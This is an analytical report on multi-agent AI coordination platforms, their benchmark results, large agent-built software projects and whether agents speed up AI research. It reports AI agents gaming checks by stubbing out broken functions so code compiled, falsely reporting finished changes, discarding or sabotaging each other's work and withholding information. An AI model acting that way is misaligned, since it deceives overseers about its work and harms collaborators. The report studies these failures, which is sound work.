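The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%. That score doesn't separate the harness's contribution from the models'. The subagents that attempt proofs can also be copies of Deep Think, so the platform can run parallel reasoning within its parallel workstreams.

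Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that the model then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

As with ARC-AGI-2, a platform led in spring and a model led by autumn, but here the two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, about 20 of the 48 problems given to Google's system were flawed, and the system may have lost points for correct answers. This probably doesn't explain most of the 50-point gap, but it could explain some of it.

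The two systems also run on different companies' models, so Astra might still gain from a harness like Google's. A score listed under a model's name may also come from more than one instance, as Deep Think shows. The FrontierMath history supports the narrower claim that a laboratory that wanted the highest score on this test could have built an elaborate platform in May or waited until September.

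So both histories are good evidence for step 3 as it applies to fixed tests. In each, a platform gave its builders a few months' lead before a new model closed the gap. They are weaker evidence for step 4, because on ARC-AGI-2 the eventual winner had taken over part of what the platform did.

### Harder tasks put single agents back below the threshold

The usual reply to the argument that platforms are a stopgap is that people give stronger models harder work, where a single agent is weak again and a platform becomes useful again. FrontierMath's tiers are a small example, since its organisers wrote new problems each time the old ones became too easy.

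Task length alone can have this effect. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It completes a 20-step task with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, well above the 45% threshold. Its chance falls to just under 45% at 80 steps and 13% at 200. If a new model cuts the error rate to one step in a thousand, the chance doesn't fall to 45% until about 800 steps. A single agent is then good enough for the old tasks, but people will soon want it to do longer ones, such as tasks with 2,000 steps.

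The reply is weaker than it seems, because falling below the threshold doesn't mean that a team will help. PlanCraft represents tasks with a long chain of steps, each dependent on the last, and splitting such a task among agents adds messages without removing any steps. A checker might help by catching errors before they spread. But a team is most likely to help with a harder task when the difficulty comes from breadth, as in the merger analysis, which has many parts that agents can do separately.

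For a platform to help, the agents also have to be able to do the parts of a task. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 15% of the Terminal-Bench tasks alone, but only 5% in the decentralized and hybrid teams that Kim and colleagues tested. In Land's experiment, every attempt was wrong on more than 20 grids, and the judges reached a correct answer on only one of them. A platform seems to be most useful when a model can do the parts but can't reliably do the whole task.

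How much real work falls in that range is unknown. Epoch AI says it is an open problem what share of tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, though it believes most economically valuable tasks can be. If that is right, the harder-tasks reply is strong. If most of the remaining hard problems are instead long and sequential, premise 1 fails in a way that favours the sceptics, because single agents would be weak at some tasks and teams would be no better at them.

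Even with stronger models, teams of agents still save time by working in parallel. Parallel work can also save computer memory, because the hardware stores intermediate results for every token in a model's context while it works. In an example from Epoch AI, an agent that does five separate subtasks in sequence still holds the material from the first four when it starts the fifth, although it needs none of it. Five agents with separate contexts avoid storing that extra material. Someone who only wants the answer sooner might therefore keep using a platform after it stops improving accuracy.

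### Training models to coordinate

The other reply is that today's platforms are temporary but coordination is not. Epoch AI took this view in August 2025 when it forecast that training would replace hand-written roles. Like ARC Prize, it cited step-by-step prompting as a precedent. Anthropic's prompts for its Research feature specified how many subagents the lead agent should start for different kinds of question. A trained model would make that choice itself, and would also decide what kinds of subagent to use, how to divide the task and what to do when two subagents interfere with each other.

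Epoch AI expected major announcements within a year or two, but noted that price-sensitive users may prefer a cheaper, worse answer. It also said future models might be designed to work in parallel internally, without separate agents.

The first prominent case came within six months. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model trained to run what the company calls an agent swarm, with up to 100 subagents. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator is given a tool for creating subagents during training and decides whether to use it and what to tell them. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices from high-scoring runs more likely.

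One difficulty is telling which agent caused a wrong final answer. The orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or a subagent may have failed at a sensible assignment. Moonshot deals with this by freezing the subagents' weights during training. To the orchestrator, a subagent is then like any other tool, and the orchestrator can learn which assignments the subagent handles well.

Another is that the orchestrator may learn to do everything itself. Early in training it divides tasks clumsily, so delegation lowers its score and it stops delegating before it has had the chance to improve. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. To prevent it, the reward has three parts:

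reward = *r*(answer) + λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish)

The second part rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. This alone would teach the orchestrator to start useless subagents, so the third part rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, until the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

The training also limits time, which Moonshot measures in critical steps. For each stage, Moonshot counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If an orchestrator takes five steps and starts ten subagents that take 20 steps each, the total is 205 steps but the critical count is 25. A tight limit on critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to delegate.

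Moonshot reports that on broad searches, the swarm reached the same result as a single agent in between a little over a fifth and a third of the critical steps. This saves time, but a swarm can still use many more tokens. On the web-search test BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a plain single agent, 74.9% as a single agent that cleared old material from its context as it filled up, and 78.4% as a swarm. A single agent could therefore get most of the swarm's 18-point gain by managing its context, and the comparison behind the remaining 3.5 points wasn't compute-matched.

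K2.5 is therefore good evidence that a company can train coordination into a model, but weaker evidence that this makes the model more accurate. Such training may still be necessary, since models don't seem to learn to coordinate just by becoming more capable. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks where helping a teammate had no downside and found that capability did not predict cooperation.

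### What the hand-built platforms leave behind

If models become able to coordinate agents themselves, the people who built platforms by hand may have contributed to that, or the laboratories may have developed this ability without them. The evidence for a contribution differs between ideas, data and software.

For ideas, the case is plausible but circumstantial. K2.5's orchestrator closely resembles the lead agent that Anthropic described in June 2025, and Anthropic's report listed failures that a trained orchestrator has to avoid. But the contract net already had managers and contractors in 1980, so Moonshot's researchers could have found the basic design in a textbook.

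Land's system can't have contributed much to Deep Think, which beat it. Their results were announced nine days apart, and Google was selling a version with parallel reasoning before Land submitted his. He has since released his code and more than seven million lines of prompts, answers and judges' reasoning. A laboratory could use this material to train a model to pick out a correct minority answer, but it is unknown whether any has done so.

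Reinforcement learning reduces the need for data from hand-built platforms, because the orchestrator generates its own examples by attempting tasks. Those tasks must reward a sensible division of labour. Moonshot says it wrote synthetic tasks for this purpose, with searches too broad for one agent to finish in the time allowed, and did not tell the model to work in parallel. A commercial platform's users supply real tasks of this kind every day, which could give its owner a training advantage, though companies rarely disclose how they use records of these tasks.

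Training doesn't replace a platform's software. A trained orchestrator can decide to start 40 subagents, but software still has to run them, pass their results back, keep two of them from overwriting the same file and stop the ones that hang. Moonshot needed that software before it could train the model. A better model does remove the need for hand-written roles and rules about which agent does what. Most people who build platforms spend their time on these roles and rules, which are probably a poor source of lasting gains.

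## What a group of agents can do that one agent cannot

The strongest case for coordination platforms rests on three limits of any single agent, and it holds even if agents reason no better together than alone. An agent's context window can't hold a large codebase. An agent does one thing after another, so a big enough job takes months. And an agent can read only what its owner has access to, so it can't answer questions that require facts from two companies that won't open their files to each other.

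Better reasoning doesn't remove these limits, but a single agent can get around the first two. It can save notes to disk and continue in a fresh context, and if there is no hurry it can do the whole job in sequence. A fair test of whether a group has a new ability is whether one agent with the same model, tools and number of tokens, but no deadline, would still fail. If that agent could do the job, the group has only saved time. If the group found more because it was free to look in more places, it has gained breadth.

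### How much time a group can save

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. The same goes for agents. If *p* is the share of a job that agents can do side by side, and *n* is the number of agents, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When *p* is 80%, 16 agents finish 1/(0.20 + 0.05) = 4 times as fast as one. Doubling the team to 32 raises this only to 4.4, and no number of agents can raise it above 5, because the other 20% of the job still takes the same time. Reorganising the job to increase *p* helps much more. At 95%, 16 agents are about 9 times as fast as one.

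The formula overstates the speed of large teams because it ignores the time spent on coordination. If each agent adds 0.5% of the original job's length in messages, waiting and merging, the fastest team has about 13 agents and is only three times as fast as one agent. A team of 64 is less than twice as fast as one agent.

Some real teams have done worse than that. Cursor, which makes a code editor, first gave all its agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that only one could write at a time. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, reports that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and that twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. Amdahl's formula would predict this result if 30% to 47% of the work had to happen in sequence, though the job itself didn't require that. Even after Cursor removed the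 lock, the agents, with nobody in charge, made small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone.

Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, workers did the tasks without talking to one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then push changes to one codebase with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and merged all the changes, but dropped it because it became a bottleneck.

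### Three large software projects

Cursor used the new arrangement to write a web browser from scratch. Two other developers have published accounts of projects on a similar scale. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner also works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so all three accounts come from people whose employers sell this kind of tool.

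| | C compiler | Port of Bun | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | About 64 at peak | Hundreds |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | Close to a week |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | Not disclosed |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Human part | One researcher designed the tests and the loop | One engineer watched the agents and corrected their instructions | Cursor's staff designed the roles and prompts |

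The compiler project had no orchestrator, and its agents could not message one another. Each worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by writing a small text file, and merged its changes into the common copy. At first there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could take a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no faster than a single agent.

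Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test. His new version compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. This raised *p*, the share of the work that can be done in parallel in Amdahl's law. The idea came from Carlini, not the agents.

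The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel on three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most standard test suites. It still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Simon Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The model mattered a great deal. Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same project, and Opus 4.5, the direct predecessor of the one he used, could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

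The port of Bun needed more supervision. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a folder began to set aside and discard one another's unfinished changes, so Sumner banned the commands that did this. He divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, when he asked them to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, they began to replace the broken functions with empty ones, which compile. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days making corrections like these.

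Sumner could judge the result because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that wasn't involved in the port. The whole suite passed before he merged the new code, but the port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new code was already in daily use.

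None of the three builders gave the same job and budget to a single agent, so nobody knows how one would have done. Carlini's agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions, and each session started with no memory of the others and learned the state of the project from its files. One agent could therefore have run those sessions one after another, in up to 224 days (16 agents × 14 days), or about seven months. The same calculation for Bun gives at most 704 days (64 × 11), or nearly two years.

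So these projects mostly show that a group of agents can finish work faster than one agent. Speed can still decide whether a project happens. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year, with no time for other fixes or features, and says that his team would never have done it. The team presumably wouldn't have waited two years for one agent to do it either.

The port benefited from independent review as well as speed. Two reviewers checked every change, seeing only the change and not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, with instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. This counts as coordination, but the instances don't have to run at the same time, so a single agent that cleared its context before reviewing its own work could probably get much of the same benefit.

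### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's experiments of 13 August 2026 did compare a group with independent agents. The group was the one mentioned earlier, in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. For comparison, Anthropic ran its usual method, which points separate agents at separate pieces of code and lets them work alone. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview, with the last two rows worked out from Anthropic's statement that roughly half of the group's finds lay outside the core code:

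| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core code | About 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | About 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group's result in the first row is almost 13 times that of the independent agents, but the group used four times as many tokens. It could also search anywhere, including outlying code where flaws may well be easier to find, while Anthropic had assigned the independent agents to each project's core directories. Within those core directories, Anthropic calls the two methods comparable per token. The table's rough figures still put the group about 50% ahead, and the last row understates the group's per-token performance in the core because it includes tokens spent elsewhere. Anthropic reports no repeated runs that would show how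 much of the gap is due to chance.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is few compared with 266. One reason is that the overlap could not have exceeded 21, so the group found over half of what the independent agents found. The other is that the code probably contained many more flaws than either search found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch, and the same arithmetic gives 133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 230 flaws in the core code. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches would tend to find the easy ones. With so many flaws available, two searches that choose their targets differently will often find different ones.

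Anthropic reports that the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The experiment can't confirm that, because the group had both a forum and the freedom to choose where to look, while the independent agents had neither. A third group of 45 agents, free to look anywhere but with no forum, would separate the two effects. This group might do badly, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices and could all start with the same files. In that case, the forum would be useful just for spreading the agents out.

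So far, the result shows that the agents searched broadly. It also shows how much depends on the model, since a group of Opus 4.8 agents with the same kind of forum found only 41 flaws.

### When agents have to change the same code

An agent that misses a flaw during a search doesn't harm the other agents' work. In most software projects, one agent's mistake can affect what the others are building, and Anthropic's second experiment tested groups on a job with many such dependencies. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents in each group changed their shared code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when someone merges them.

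Anthropic tracked how many pull requests the groups merged, and how far agents worked on files that others had partly written.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code shared between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, with a steep fall as groups grew from 10 to 80 | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, because each agent kept to its own files |
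| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but neither closed many. Agents in the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. It made little difference whether Anthropic told the agents to form teams as they liked, gave them set roles, or appointed one as chief executive.

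All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their controls were incomprehensible. Better coordination helped the later models merge more code, but it didn't produce a better game. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste. A single agent might have done no better, but Anthropic didn't report a run with one.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents with a single agent on 652 coding tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features that can coexist but usually require changes to the same code. In the paired condition, each agent writes one feature in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, but they can't see each other's files. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent writes both features.

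Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs had plenty of steps. Agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits, especially when one agent opened with a plan, but did not significantly change the success rate. Edits that merge without conflict can still produce a broken program. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

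On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to coordination getting harder. But if each extra agent added another feature that had to work, part of the drop may come from having more features to get right. A pair that succeeds 68.6% of the time gets each feature right about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time. The measured rates are lower, so worse coordination probably explains some of the drop, but not all of it.

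CooperBench's agents worked under harsher conditions than those in the large projects. They had to rely on their partner's account of its code, whereas Carlini's agents could pull in each other's finished code at any time. The models CooperBench tested are also about a year old, and the game experiment suggests that newer ones merge their work more reliably. Still, CooperBench is among the clearest evidence that dividing a job can make the result worse when the parts depend on each other.

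Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. One reason is that a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to communicate, or 28 for a team of eight and 496 for a team of 32. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for a similar effect in agents by having teams of 1 to 32, all using the same Kimi model, build eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and rose after that.

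The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a team of eight used more tokens than a single agent. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size based on tokens per agent, but this is weak evidence of efficiency because tokens per agent can fall while the total rises. The measure also doesn't account for whether the applications worked.

A separate test of quality compared the paper's own centralized team design with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, using nearly the same number of tokens. The team averaged 215 seconds and Claude Code 160, though most of that gap comes from one application. These are tiny jobs of a few thousand tokens each, so a team has little work to divide.

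### Why groups fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify these failures. It uses records of popular multi-agent frameworks to identify 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design or specification of the system, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Only the second group is strictly about coordination. A single agent can also get a vague task or stop before checking its answer, so some failures that people blame on teamwork would also happen with one agent.

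Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs by hand to find the cause of each failure. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise about its own code, for example by reporting a finished change that wasn't there. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, often because one asked a direct question and got no reply.

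Much of this comes from lost context, the coordination tax described earlier. An agent in a pair has only a sentence or two about its partner's edits and must work out how they affect its own code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes this worse. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose files they can't open. The successful pairs overcame this by sending very specific details, such as exact line numbers, that left little to take on trust.

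Agents also make conflicting decisions, sometimes because people have given them conflicting instructions. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. But the Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, so greater capability didn't simply make agents more peaceful.

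Correlated mistakes are less familiar, because groups of people rarely make them to the same degree. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all resent their requests many times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. One person doing this would be only a nuisance, but when a whole group does it at once, the system stops working for everyone.

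These causes call for different remedies. Shared files and precise messages restore some of the lost context. An orchestrator, or clear ownership of files, prevents many conflicting decisions. These remedies do little about correlated mistakes, because an orchestrator running on the same model is likely to miss the same errors as the workers. Checks from outside the model, such as GCC or Bun's test suite, helped with these in the large projects.

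### When the facts are held in different places

More time doesn't help a single agent overcome the third limit. If a hospital and an insurer can't show each other their records, one agent can't read both. An agent on each side could still reach a joint decision by exchanging only what the rules allow. This is the best candidate for something a group can do that one agent cannot, so it matters how well agents pool what they know.

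Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on small mazes in three ways: alone with the whole map, alone with two half-maps, and paired with a copy of the same model, with each agent seeing about half the map. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the whole map. About a third did noticeably worse when they had to combine the two half-maps themselves, and almost all did worse again in pairs. Since a pair has the same information as one agent with both halves, this second drop comes from having to communicate. It was especially large for small models trained to imitate bigger ones. Pairs recovered much of the loss when a stronger model made the opening moves before a weaker one took over, probably because the first few messages settle how the two agents will describe the map.

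Agents sometimes don't share information even when sharing has no downside. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each needs pieces from the others to finish its tasks. Sending a piece carries no penalty, the sender keeps its copy, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks for pieces and always sends them when asked completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents running OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and agents running the weaker o3-mini 50%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%.

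To find out why, the experimenters automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they could make requests and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only answered, they reached 15%. They were evidently withholding information that they could have sent without giving anything up. A small bonus for each honest answer led several models to share it. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% even when software answered all its requests, so it had a different problem.

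Both studies used models from 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested newer models on a hidden-profile task. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. As usual in such tasks, the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Across 400 decisions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it ran on.

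The low scores agree with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's results with much smaller models, but the 85% is new. An agent with only the shared facts and its own would lean towards the wrong option, so the Mythos 5 groups did something their members couldn't have done separately. This is the best evidence in these experiments for a new ability, but its scope is narrow. Where it is legal and practical to give one agent all the facts, that agent does better than the group and costs less.

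Where nobody may do that, the agents are likely to belong to different owners, and some may have reasons to mislead. Anthropic also tested an agent that had to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that trusts its partners less will do better on this test, but it may do worse on the hidden-profile task, where the group has to believe one member who contradicts the rest.

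## Whether the platforms speed up AI development

A platform that adds little on most tasks could still matter a great deal if it helped AI companies finish their next models sooner. This indirect route to more capable AI depends on four premises:

1. Groups of agents already do much of the work of AI research.
2. Poor coordination limits what they achieve, more than poor judgement, scarce computing power or slow human review does.
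3. Better coordination therefore makes AI progress faster.
4. A platform built outside the leading laboratories gives them something they would not soon have built themselves.

The evidence best supports a weaker version of premise 1, that agents do much of the work, whether or not they work in groups.

### How much research the agents do

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level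 prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A scale with discrete levels can also exaggerate a change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would have raised them all to AL4 at once.

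Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure doesn't measure how many of the agents worked together. A thousand engineers who each ran 30 unconnected agents would produce the same number.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this more than three days of research output, but OpenAI counted the hours agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that runs around the clock logs three eight-hour workdays a day,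 so the figure equals about one agent running continuously for each person at work.

OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents, and the number is rising. This is the closest either company comes to measuring the use of agent groups, but it doesn't distinguish agents working together from agents working on unrelated tasks.

Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It still seems safe to conclude that agents do a large and growing part of the work at both. It is unknown how much of that work depends on agents working together.

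### What holds the agents back

OpenAI's figures suggest that coordination isn't the main obstacle, because agents still need help with separate pieces of research, even before they have to combine them. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say why people intervened, so some interventions may have been trivial.

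OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to reporting the results. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. But high-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue. Either the agents lack the judgement for this or OpenAI prefers to leave such decisions to its staff, and a better messaging system between agents would not change either.

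Human review limits development at Anthropic because Claude now produces code faster than people can check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If reviewers can approve 100 changes a day and agents already submit 90, doubling the number of agents adds only ten approved changes a day. A platform could help if its agents checked one another well enough for people to check less, as the reviewers in the Bun port did to some extent. The review problem is therefore partly a coordination problem, but solving it requires reliable checking more than extra agents.

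It is less clear whether computing power is a limit. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to better agents alone.

In the result most favourable to coordination, reported by The Next Web, nine agents with a shared forum worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's score and the score the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23%.

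Nine agents working in parallel can try far more ideas than two people. The agents could see from an automatic score which ideas worked, so they needed little of the judgement that researchers use when no such score exists. Crediting the forum would also require knowing what nine agents would have achieved without one.

Coordination is therefore one limit among several, and probably not the main one at present. That could change as models improve. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time, and managing thousands of agents might be one of them.

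### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

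METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to figures quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, because the interval doesn't cover all possible errors.

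Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explains the difference by saying it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

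As thezvi acknowledges, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. One very good model could produce such a jump. A lasting change of pace would suggest that the research process itself had become faster, but the data points that favour a lasting change come from the unreleased models, which outsiders can't check.

METR lists other weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on everything else. The years from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any normal year afterwards look fast. METR notes that its figure could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress up again.

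METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI use alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The pace of AI progress has changed before without help from coordination platforms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before they answer.

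### How much a faster researcher speeds up progress

A platform would speed up AI progress mainly by making researchers more productive, so it matters how much one leads to the other. Anthropic has reported that its engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, which, as The Decoder notes, the company itself considers an overstatement of their productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold rise in code would imply for research. Its simplest formula, the Cobb-Douglas function from economics, is

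researcher uplift = *M*^β

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR's range falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

*M* is the weakest part of this estimate, because AI-written code can be wordy. If half of the new code were unnecessary, *M* would be 4 and the uplift would be only 2.

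Staff surveys give much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR reasonably treats these answers as very weak evidence. In its own randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and advised it to survey more people and offer finer-grained answer options.

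Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not show how much faster the whole company advances. Anthropic estimated earlier in 2026 that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and disputes the estimate. Its author guesses that about five times as fast would be enough, and understands a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eight times.

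These estimates allow a rough calculation of a new platform's effect, assuming that progress rises as a constant power of staff speed and that the platform makes every researcher at a laboratory 10% faster.

| Estimate | Staff speed-up that would double progress | Gain in progress from staff working 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40-fold | 1.8% |
| AI Futures Project model | About 8-fold | 3.2% |
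| Redwood Research | About 5-fold | 4.2% |

METR's November findings are evidence against the top row. Staff reported a 12-fold uplift, which is probably too high, yet progress seems to have roughly doubled. If AI use caused most of that increase, doubling progress takes far less than the top row's 40-fold uplift. But even in the bottom row, a 10% improvement for researchers becomes about 4% for the laboratory.

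### Why the platform's share is hard to isolate

None of these figures shows what the platforms contributed. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's staff got better models and ran more agents, and they had six months to learn how to use them. The software around the models presumably improved too.

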